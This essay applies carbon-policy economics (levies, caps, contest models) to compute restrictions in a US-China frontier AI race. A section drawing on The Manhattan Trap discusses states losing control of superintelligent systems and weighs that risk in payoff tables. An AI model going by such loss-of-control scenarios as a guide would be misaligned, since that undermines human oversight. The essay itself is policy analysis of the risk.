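# Levies, caps and security rivalry in an international AI race

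## Levies, caps and the difference between carbon and AI

A government that wants to reduce a harmful activity can use a levy or a cap. A levy, which economists also call a price instrument, charges a fixed amount for each unit of the activity and lets people decide how many units to pay for. A cap, or quantity instrument, limits the total but leaves the cost of complying uncertain.

Climate policy has used both levies and caps since the 1990s. According to Hsu's encyclopedia chapter *Prices versus quantities*, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland enacted carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992, and the European Union's capped market covered more than 11,000 emitters when he wrote. The latest count, in the World Bank's *direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), is 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average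 price of nearly $21 a tonne.

Researchers now also propose levies and caps for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They worry that these systems could do harm far beyond the companies and countries that build them. Climate policy is the natural place to look for guidance, but the states that build frontier AI also compete for security, which may change how a levy or cap works.

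### When the regulator knows the costs

A hypothetical power company emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each tonne does $60 of damage to other people. The first tonne costs the company about $20 to avoid and each further tonne costs $1 more than the one before, so the fortieth costs about $60. With a levy of $60 a tonne, the company avoids the 40 tonnes that cost less than that to avoid and pays the levy on the other 60. With a cap of 60 tonnes, it has to avoid the same 40, and the last of them again costs about $60. That $60 is the cap's shadow price, the amount that permission to emit one more tonne would be worth to the company.

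The company spends $1,600 on cuts under either the levy or the cap, but under the levy it also pays the government $3,600. The government collects the same amount under the cap if it sells its 60 permits at $60 each instead of giving them away.

A levy equal to the harm that one more unit does to outsiders is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist A. C. Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. It makes polluters take into account harm that they would otherwise leave to others. Caps can be refined in a comparable way when there are many polluters, by letting them trade permits, an idea Hsu credits to John Dales's work of 1968. Polluters that find cutting expensive can then buy permits from those that find it cheap.

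*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, starts from the premise that a planner with full knowledge can reach the same result with a levy or a cap. Any advantage of one over the other must therefore come from what the planner does not know.

### When the regulator has to guess

Now suppose the company's costs are equally likely to turn out $20 a tonne higher or lower than expected, and the regulator has to choose before finding out which. Under the $60 levy, the company will avoid 20 tonnes if costs are high and 60 if they are low, so it will emit 80 tonnes or 40. Under the cap, it will emit 60 tonnes either way, and the shadow price will be $80 if costs are high and $40 if they are low.

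Permit prices do swing in practice. Hsu cites the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a capped market for power stations in nine north-eastern American states, where the auction price fell 30% between June and September 2009 as the financial crisis cut emissions. He argues that companies already under their cap had no reason to cut further, while a tax would have kept the incentive in place.

How much each kind of error matters depends on how the damage per tonne changes as emissions rise. If every tonne does $60 of harm regardless of the total, the levy causes no error, because the company faces the right price whatever its costs. The cap makes it avoid 20 tonnes too many when costs are high and 20 too few when they are low, and each mistake wastes $200. If instead each tonne does $2 more damage than the one before, and the sixtieth does $60, then when costs are high the levy lets through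 an eightieth tonne that does about $100 of damage.

| Average loss against the best possible outcome | Levy of $60 | Cap of 60 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Every tonne does $60 of damage | $0 | $200 |
| Each tonne does $2 more damage than the one before | $267 | $67 |

Weitzman worked out the general rule. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity, when the planner sets each as well as possible, is approximately

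s(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where s is the variance of the marginal cost of restraint, a measure of how far the planner's estimate may be from the truth. C″ is the slope of that marginal cost: how much more each further unit of restraint costs than the last. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, and it is negative, because each further unit of restraint prevents a little less harm than the one before. In the example s is 400 (20 squared) and C″ is 1. With constant damage B″ is 0 and the levy comes out $200 ahead. With climbing damage B″ is −2 and the cap comes out $200 ahead, as in the table.

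The formula is the sum of two terms. The first, s/(2C″), is what a levy saves by letting the company cut more when cutting is cheap and less when it is expensive. The second, sB″/(2C″²), accounts for the harm that results because the quantity varies under a levy. If damage is steep, years with high quantities do more harm than years with low quantities prevent. Steep damage therefore favours a cap, because even a small overshoot is harmful and only a cap rules it out. Steep costs favour a levy, because a company whose costs climb quickly will not adjust much in response to a slightly wrong price, whereas a slightly wrong cap can force it into very expensive cuts. The choice depends on which of the two slopes is larger.

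Wrongly choosing the levy can cost far more than wrongly choosing the cap, though. If the damage still climbs at $2 a tonne and only the slope of the company's costs varies, the cap is better by $1,200 at a slope of 0.5, and the two instruments tie at a slope of 2. At steeper slopes the levy is better, but never by more than $25. Its advantage shrinks towards nothing as costs become steeper still, because a company that can hardly change its output produces about the same amount under either rule. Weitzman noticed this asymmetry and thought that planners unsure of both slopes would often prefer quantities in order to avoid very bad mistakes.

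Some features of his model matter outside pollution. Uncertainty about the benefits does not affect the choice between a levy and a cap unless benefits and costs tend to be high together. That favours the cap, because a levy produces less restraint when costs are high, which is when restraint is worth most. Having many producers with unrelated costs favours the levy, because a single price leads those who can cut most cheaply to cut the most. His examples of a benefit that changes abruptly at a threshold include the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence.

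For carbon dioxide, the comparison mostly favours a levy. The gas stays in the atmosphere for more than a century, so one year's emissions add little to the stock, and an extra tonne does nearly the same damage whether that year's emissions are high or low. Hsu draws the usual conclusion that a tax is likely to go less wrong than a cap. He adds that the argument weakens if the climate is close to a tipping point, past which the damage would be grave and irreversible.

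### Carbon restraint is a public good

A government can collect the levy from the power company or enforce the cap on it. For carbon, the main difficulty is that no government has this power over countries.

Avoided emissions are a public good because nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne avoided in Brazil helps Norway as much as a tonne avoided in Norway. A country that would suffer a tenth of the damage in the example spares itself $6 of harm by avoiding a tonne at home. Doing so costs at least $20, so the country does nothing, although the world would have gained $60. It also gains $6, for free, from every tonne that another country avoids. Benefiting from other countries' restraint while supplying none is called free-riding.

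A free-riding country welcomes its neighbours' emissions cuts and would like them to cut more. As long as the damage per tonne stays constant, those cuts give it no new reason to emit. At worst, it does nothing to cut its own emissions. A climate treaty has to get each member to pay for cuts that mostly benefit other countries.

Industry can also move to wherever the charge is lowest. Faivre and Cen (2026), in their survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect that a tax on the electricity or water that data centres use might similarly lead AI companies to move their computing offshore to the cheapest jurisdiction.

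### Why proposals act on compute

A levy or a cap needs a unit of measurement, which for carbon is the tonne. Most proposals for frontier AI use compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure the compute in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

The three technical inputs to AI are compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are much harder to control than compute, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute. Training frontier models takes thousands of specialised chips in large, power-hungry data centres, which are detectable. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to sell them to a buyer. Computing power is easy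 to measure and report. A handful of firms dominate several steps in making the chips.

Faivre and Cen note that the economists Korinek and Lockwood have considered taxing compute and tokens, the small chunks of text that AI systems read and write. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) gives a charge on the FLOP each company uses as one example of a Pigouvian tax on AI.

International proposals lean towards caps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that they rely largely on controlling hardware. Four set strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest threshold in one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is 10^22 FLOP, the point at which monitoring of training runs begins. That is about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Dean and Larsen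 (2026) propose a softer variant in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which would let companies keep their chips but limit how they use them. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

Compute is only a proxy for the capabilities people fear. The treaty's drafters say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they use compute because recent advances have come mainly from using more of it. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised systems with dangerous abilities may need little compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the harm a unit of compute can do depends on the algorithms and the system being trained, so any levy or cap on compute would need regular adjustment.

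### Restraint when rank is at stake

Suppose you could choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house, according to *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005). But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday where others get six, and two weeks where others get one, most choose the four weeks and don't mind having less than others. Housing is what the economist Fred Hirsch (1976) called a positional good, one whose value to its owner depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. The value of holiday time depends much less on that comparison.

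Frank argues that people overspend on the most positional goods, those whose value depends most on how they compare with what others have. Each buyer's extra spending lowers the value of what the others already own, so they spend more too, and everyone ends up with the same rank and less money for other things. He says an arms race between rival nations has the same structure. A country may feel some discomfort if it consumes less than its rival, but it could lose its independence if it has fewer weapons, so both countries build up arms and neither is safer.

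None of this counts against levies in general. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) proposes a remedy for such contests that is modelled on pollution charges. But its contestants are people such as job candidates who buy ever more expensive interview suits, and they live under a government that can tax all of them. They also stand to lose a job offer, which matters much less than a country's independence.

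Restraint in building frontier AI is partly a public good, as restraint on carbon is. If the most capable systems endanger everyone, a state that holds back makes all the others a little safer, and each will be tempted to leave restraint to the rest. But states also have a positional stake in AI, the part of a state's payoff that depends on being ahead of its rival rather than on its own level of capability. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump turned down a proposed slowdown on this ground, saying that America must stay ahead of China.

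Because the stake in AI is positional, restraint has a different effect on other states than it does with carbon. A country that leaves carbon cuts to its neighbours gets the same slightly better climate as they do. A state that keeps building AI while its rival holds back takes the lead, and it would lose the lead if it held back alone, a loss that no country suffers by closing a coal plant. It therefore has a reason to build more than it would without a rival, even under a levy or a cap. Which of the two would still restrain it depends on how large a charge it would pay to stay ahead and how much it would risk to exceed the cap undetected.

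## Why governments care about being ahead in AI

The more a state values being ahead, the larger the charge it will pay to stay there. Let V be the amount of money a state would pay to move from certainly behind its rival to certainly ahead. If V is small, a modest levy will make the state buy less compute, and the state will have little reason to risk cheating on a cap. The larger V is, the less either rule will restrain the state.

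People who say their country must win the AI race often combine three claims: that states care about rank, that they value it very highly, and that the race will end with one country permanently ahead. Each claim needs its own evidence. A government could care about rank the way it cares about Olympic medals, and give up little for it. It could also value a lead highly but expect to lose and regain it many times.

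V depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. Suppose being ahead is worth $100 billion a year to a state. If its rival always catches up within six months, V is $50 billion. If the lead lasts forever and the state discounts future benefits at 5% a year, V is $2 trillion. In this invented example, V is forty times larger when the lead is permanent, even though the annual benefit is the same.

### Why states mind a rival's gains

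The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why rank matters in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If a country enlarges its army because it fears invasion, to its neighbour it looks like it is preparing to invade, so the neighbour enlarges its own army. The two are then in the kind of arms race that Frank described, although neither wanted a war.

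Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defending is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening others much. A peaceful state can also buy only defensive weapons, and others can see that it has, if the two kinds can be told apart. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the weapons apart.

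In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring one would mean intruding on a state's military and economic secrets. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. Whether AI gives attackers an overall advantage is much less clear.

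Joseph Grieco, another political scientist, put the concern with rank into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He was answering scholars who thought that cheating was the main obstacle to agreements between states. Grieco replied that a state may refuse even a deal that everyone would keep, because its partner would gain more from it. He wrote a state's payoff as

U = V − k(W − V)

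where V is the state's own gain from the deal, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Grieco's V is a different quantity from the value of being ahead, although the letter is the same.

Suppose a joint safety rule would be worth $10 billion to the United States and $14 billion to China. If k is 1, the American payoff is $10 billion minus the $4 billion gap, or $6 billion, and the United States signs. If k is above 2.5, the payoff is negative, and the United States rejects a rule that would have left it $10 billion better off. Grieco expected k to be low between close allies and to rise as a relationship approached war.

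Two replies appeared in 1991. In one, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal agreed that a concern with relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less when there are several. A state that refuses a good deal with one partner then falls behind all the others that accept such deals. He also found that the concern does much less damage when the two states are not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

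Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* traced the difficulty of cooperation to the threat of force. In his model, states care only about how well they do themselves, but a state that gains more than its partner today may be able to use those gains to attack tomorrow. Cooperation breaks down when that threat is real. When war would be too damaging for anyone to start one, the same states can accept unequal gains, because the partner cannot use its larger share to attack them.

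AI looks like Snidal's hard case, since two countries lead and President Trump says no others are close. Whether AI meets Powell's condition is harder to judge. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which would make war between them extremely destructive, but either could use better AI in cyberattacks that stop well short of war.

### What the two governments say and do

American and Chinese officials first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023. When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway systems as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November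 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

President Trump's second administration began by treating regulation itself as a danger. In February 2025 Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used even stronger language about China, saying that if it pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

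Later that month Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards. They agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the administration's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Trump told reporters on 26 September that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

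Bessent set out a narrower kind of cooperation in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the US and Chinese governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

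Six days later the administration announced new limits on China's access to American chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and the rule would require operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. China threatened countermeasures the next day. The rule is a fair example of Jervis's dilemma because Washington describes it as a matter of national security, while Beijing has long seen such controls as an effort to hold China back.

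Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. That day Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control and stifle" AI, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

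On 20 November Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so its terms are known only from Bessent's account. Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails" with China, but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

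None of the measures the two governments have agreed on would slow either of them down. An incident channel and a rule about human decisions do not change the two countries' relative positions, which is roughly what Grieco's formula would predict for two states with a high k. Bessent similarly said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to as much as the relationship can support. He told a panel covered by VOA that the United States leads, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

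Xi's calls for coordination are weak evidence that China cares less about being ahead. A country that is behind loses less from rules that restrain the leader, so it could favour them for competitive reasons as well as safety. But it would resist a limit that froze the gap. Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, has proposed slowing frontier development while blocking chip sales to China. Asked about such calls on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "threat narratives" and took no position on the mechanism, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express.

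### How long a lead lasts

The legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the race is partly a story that suits the people who tell it. Companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories, so both present regulation as helping the enemy. He quotes a submission on AI policy in which OpenAI warned the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

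A motive for exaggerating does not make a claim false, and Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems. His stronger evidence is about how long leads last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, because AI is software and spreads quickly. If that is typical, a state that gives up safety rules for speed gains a lead of months, and V in the earlier example is nearer $50 billion than $2 trillion.

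The evidence since then is more mixed. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Leaders of Chinese laboratories said they were short of compute, and some thought they might never catch up. Those leaders may have reasons to sound pessimistic, such as wanting more state support. A small gap in test scores can also hide a large gap in the abilities that matter most for security.

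Past leads may also be a poor guide to future ones. Many people in the American industry expect that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, will pull away from everyone else. They expect the system to improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. This remains a prediction, since nobody has observed self-improvement putting a company so far ahead that rivals could not catch up.

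The prediction of a permanent lead can account for most of V even if a government thinks it is unlikely to come true. If a government sees a 10% chance that the lead will be permanent and a 90% chance that it will last six months, V is 0.1 × $2 trillion plus 0.9 × $50 billion, or $245 billion. About four-fifths of that comes from the possibility of a permanent lead. Abiri's evidence therefore lowers V a great deal, but V would fall close to $50 billion only if governments came to believe that a permanent lead is almost impossible.

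He would have to persuade governments, because V is what a state would give for a lead, whether or not its reasons are good. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could provoke an attack just as a true one could. An exaggerated story about the race can raise V for as long as leaders believe it.

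### Whether the best model gives the advantage

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's technology, doubts that inventing a technology first is what makes a country powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that industrial revolutions have changed which countries lead because some countries spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economies. This can take decades and depends on having enough people with the right practical skills. He compares this with the more familiar explanation, that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

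His cases include the United States overtaking Britain in the late nineteenth century. Germany was strong in the new chemical industry, but American firms spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, and American engineering schools trained people to use them. A century later Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips. Many Americans expected it to take the lead, but the United States adopted computers more widely and Japan did not overtake it.

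If AI follows the same pattern, having the most capable model matters less than how many hospitals, factories and ministries can use a good one. Countries can still compete over adoption, so V remains, but less of it depends on training the next frontier system. A lead of a few months would then be worth little by itself, because rivals would have years to catch up on adoption.

Chinese policy seems to fit Ding's view better than American policy does. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that China sees "multiple races" and is concentrating on using AI in manufacturing and other industries. Aalok Mehta of the same centre describes a belief in Washington that there is a single winner-takes-all race. If both descriptions are right, Washington would weigh a charge on the compute used to train frontier systems against a much larger V than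 Beijing would.

American officials disagree about how much of China's strategy is deliberate. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, does not think China fell behind on purpose. A country that cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier has good reason to say it is pursuing a different goal.

Ding's evidence is also about productivity over decades, and a military advantage may come sooner. An agency that acquires a much better hacking model can use it at once, without retraining a workforce. His argument is more convincing about the economic part of V than about the part that comes from fear of attack.

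### What a stronger rival could do to a nuclear power

The largest estimates of V come from the fear that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. In his view, even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

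If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China would lose its independence by falling behind in AI, which removes the biggest reason for an almost unlimited V. In Powell's terms, both governments could accept unequal gains because neither could use them to conquer the other. The leader could still harm the other state by stealing secrets, disrupting infrastructure or gaining an economic edge, but a state can put a finite value on losses of that kind.

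Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Being ahead of a rival state does not protect against that, and preventing it is a public good, like cutting carbon emissions.

Fearon's conclusion depends on engineering that nobody has tried, and leaders may not share his confidence. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. That state would have a very large V even if Fearon's analysis were correct.

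### When the winner cannot control the system

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman raise a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The case for racing assumes that artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply racing would be extremely dangerous. A state that saw its rival about to win could attack to prevent it. Both states would have reason to neglect safety and could lose control of what they built. A government that kept control would hold so much power that liberal democracy might not survive.

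They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis used the same structure, which he took from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers to stay at his post if he expects the others to stay at theirs.

Whether Katzke and Futerman are right depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI system. Suppose V, the value of being ahead, is $2 trillion, and an uncontrolled system would cost each state $10 trillion whoever built it. If neither state races, each keeps an even chance of being ahead, worth $1 trillion. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

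| Payoff to one state, in trillions of dollars | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that the winner loses control | 1.0 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| 2% chance that the winner loses control | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

If the chance of losing control is 30%, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because racing alone would bring a loss of 1.6 instead of a gain of 1.0. At 2%, it should race whatever its rival does, although both would do better if neither raced. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of losing control passes about 8%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real chance, and a government eager to win has an incentive to believe a low one.

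The danger changes V surprisingly little. At 30%, a state that expects its rival to race still gets −2.3 by racing and −3.0 by holding back. Moving from certainly behind to certainly ahead is still worth $1.4 trillion (the difference between −1.6 and −3.0), because the rival's uncontrolled system would harm the state as much as its own would. The danger does make an agreement more valuable, since both states would now be much better off if neither raced.

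V can even rise if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it expects a 30% chance of losing control if it wins, and a 40% chance that its rival loses control if the rival wins. Being ahead is then worth $2.4 trillion, up from the original $2 trillion, because winning also makes disaster less likely. Bessent argued similarly in November that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

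### Would they pay almost any price?

No official has put a figure on V. Taken literally, Bessent's "nothing else would matter" means that the United States should accept any sacrifice to avoid falling behind, but American policy does not follow that rule. The government still licenses sales to China of the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A state that put no limit on V would be unlikely to sell its rival the means of catching up, unless it thought the sales would slow China's own chip industry.

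After Shenzhen, Trump's main complaint about strict rules was also about money. He said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection would apply even if China had no AI industry. Governments that oppose limits on AI may be protecting profits, jobs and share prices, and a levy can influence those concerns more easily than it can influence a fear of defeat.

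There is good evidence, though, that both governments care about rank. The United States has restricted chip sales at some cost to its own companies and despite Chinese threats, and China is trying to build its own chip industry. It is also reasonable to think V is large, because even a modest chance of a permanent lead is worth a lot of money. But the claim that either state would pay almost any price is an assumption. We cannot tell from official speeches whether V is $200 billion or $2 trillion, and a levy that would restrain a state at the lower figure might have little effect at the higher one.

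## What a levy does when two states compete to be ahead

A state that wants to be ahead will keep buying compute until the improvement in its chances from one more unit is worth less than the unit costs. A levy raises the cost, so the state buys less. How much less depends on V, the value of being ahead, and on how strongly extra compute affects the chance of being ahead.

Economists study such rivalries with contest models, in which each side's chance of winning a prize depends on how much it spends compared with the others. In the examples below, two states compete for a prize worth V. Amounts are in units of $100 million, and one unit of compute costs 1 before any levy. A V of 400 means $40 billion, a little less than the value of the six-month lead in the earlier example. A V of 20,000 means $2 trillion, the earlier value of a permanent lead.

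### When each state's share of the compute decides

In the simplest contest model, a state's chance of being ahead equals its share of the two states' compute. A state with 60 units out of 100 has a 60% chance. Economists call this a ratio contest, or a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it. If the first state buys x1 units and the second x2, a unit costs c, and the levy adds t, the first state's payoff is

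V·x1/(x1 + x2) − (c + t)·x1

One more unit raises the first state's chance by about x2/(x1 + x2)². The state buys more as long as V times that increase is greater than c + t. Because the two states are alike, they end up with the same amount, x, and the increase from one more unit becomes 1/(4x). Each state therefore stops buying when V/(4x) equals c + t, which gives

x = V / (4(c + t))

With V at 400, c at 1 and no levy, each state buys 100 units. A 101st unit would raise its chance of being ahead from 50% to about 50.25%, a gain worth about 1, which is what the unit costs.

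| V | Levy per unit | Units each state buys | Each state's spending on compute | Levy each state pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 | 3 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 25 | 25 | 975 |

At a V of 400, a levy of 3 cuts each state's compute by three-quarters, even though both states want to be ahead as much as before. The levy doesn't make them poorer, because each state spends V/4 in total whatever the levy is and still has an even chance of winning. The money that goes to the levy would otherwise have been spent on chips that cancel out the rival's.

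If V is ten times larger, the same levy leaves each state with 250 units, more than it would have bought at the lower V with no levy. Holding both states to 25 units would take a levy of 39, or $3.9 billion on compute that costs $100 million. A determined rival is a state whose V is very large compared with the cost of the compute it needs. In this model such a state does respond to a levy, but the levy has to grow almost in proportion to V to keep its compute at the same level.

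The regulator therefore has to guess V, and the earlier estimates ranged from $50 billion to $2 trillion. If the regulator charged 3 believing V was 400, and V was really 4,000, the two states would buy ten times as much compute as planned. The regulator could then work out V from the purchases and raise the levy, as long as both states reported their compute honestly and accepted a levy that kept rising.

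### When the size of the lead decides

Ten extra units matter a great deal in a ratio contest if the rival has 10 units, and hardly at all if it has 1,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a different contest in which only the gap between the two sides counts. The first state's chance of being ahead is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x1 − x2)))

where k measures how much a given gap matters. If k is 0.02, a lead of 10 units gives a 55% chance of being ahead, a lead of 50 gives 73% and a lead of 100 gives 88%, whether the rival has 10 units or 10,000.

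Hirshleifer was thinking partly of battles, where an army gains a great deal by going from slightly smaller than its opponent to slightly larger. He thought the ratio form suited fighting on uniform ground with full information. He expected the difference form to apply where the losing side can retreat, information is poor and the winner tires, so that the loser doesn't lose everything.

When the two states are level, one more unit raises the chance of being ahead by k/4, so it is worth Vk/4. This value doesn't fall as both states build more, as it does in a ratio contest. Something else has to stop them, and the natural candidate is rising cost. Suppose chips, power and sites become scarcer as a state expands, so that with x units already bought the next one costs c + gx. Each state then buys until c + t + gx equals Vk/4, which gives

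x = (Vk/4 − c − t) / g

If V is 20,000, k is 0.02, and c and g are both 1, one more unit is worth 100, so without a levy each state buys 99 units. A levy of 1 lowers that to 98. The same levy halved each state's compute in the first example because it doubled the price of every unit, but here the last unit costs 100, so the levy adds only 1%. Cutting each state's purchase to 25 units would take a levy of 74.

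Some of this weakness comes from the rising costs and the larger prize, and would appear in a ratio contest too. With the same rising costs and a V of 39,600, two states in such a contest would also buy 99 units each, and a levy of 1 would cut that only to about 98.5. But a levy can work even when the smallest lead decides the contest. If the state with the most compute always wins and every unit costs 1, the two states choose their amounts at random, because either could beat a predictable rival by buying slightly more. With V at 400, they buy 200 units each on average, and a levy of 3 cuts that to 50.

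The effect of a levy depends on its size relative to the price of the last unit a state buys. In a difference contest with rising costs, the states bid that price up to Vk/4, so a higher k makes a given levy weaker. If k were 0.002 instead of 0.02, a state would need ten times the lead for the same advantage. Each state would buy only 9 units, and a levy of 1 would cut purchases by a ninth. A levy on compute is therefore weak when a small absolute lead decides a large prize and states have already pushed up the cost of gaining that lead.

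A very large levy can nevertheless stop both sides from spending in the difference contest, which no levy can do in the ratio contest. Hirshleifer showed that two sides in a ratio contest never both stay out, because if neither spends anything, the smallest purchase raises the buyer's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. In a difference contest the first unit adds very little, so both sides can stay out if V is no more than 4/k when a unit costs 1. In the example above, a levy of 99 would end the race, but that means charging $9.9 billion for a unit that costs $100 million at the start.

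### Which contest is closer to AI

Theory doesn't settle which form of contest model is right. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya survey the foundations of these models and sort the ways of deriving them into four types, all of which can produce the family that includes the ratio form. The choice for AI has to depend on how compute turns into a lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the difference form with arrival dates instead of compute. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Only the gaps between their arrival dates affect who wins. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5, and a company a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time.

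Measuring the lead in months changes how much a levy on compute can do, because each extra unit of compute saves less time than the one before. In Gan's baseline, the companies put half their compute into research and arrive after 18 months. If one of them halves its research compute, it arrives after 22.1 months, and by his formula halving it again adds about another four and a half months. Equal percentage cuts cause roughly equal delays, so a difference contest in dates behaves much like a ratio contest in compute. The case for a levy is therefore stronger than in the previous example, since a charge that halves purchases has a similar effect on timing at any scale.

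On the same figures, the effect on timing may be modest. In this model, a levy that halved everyone's research compute would delay them all by about four months, partly because compute would still double every six months.

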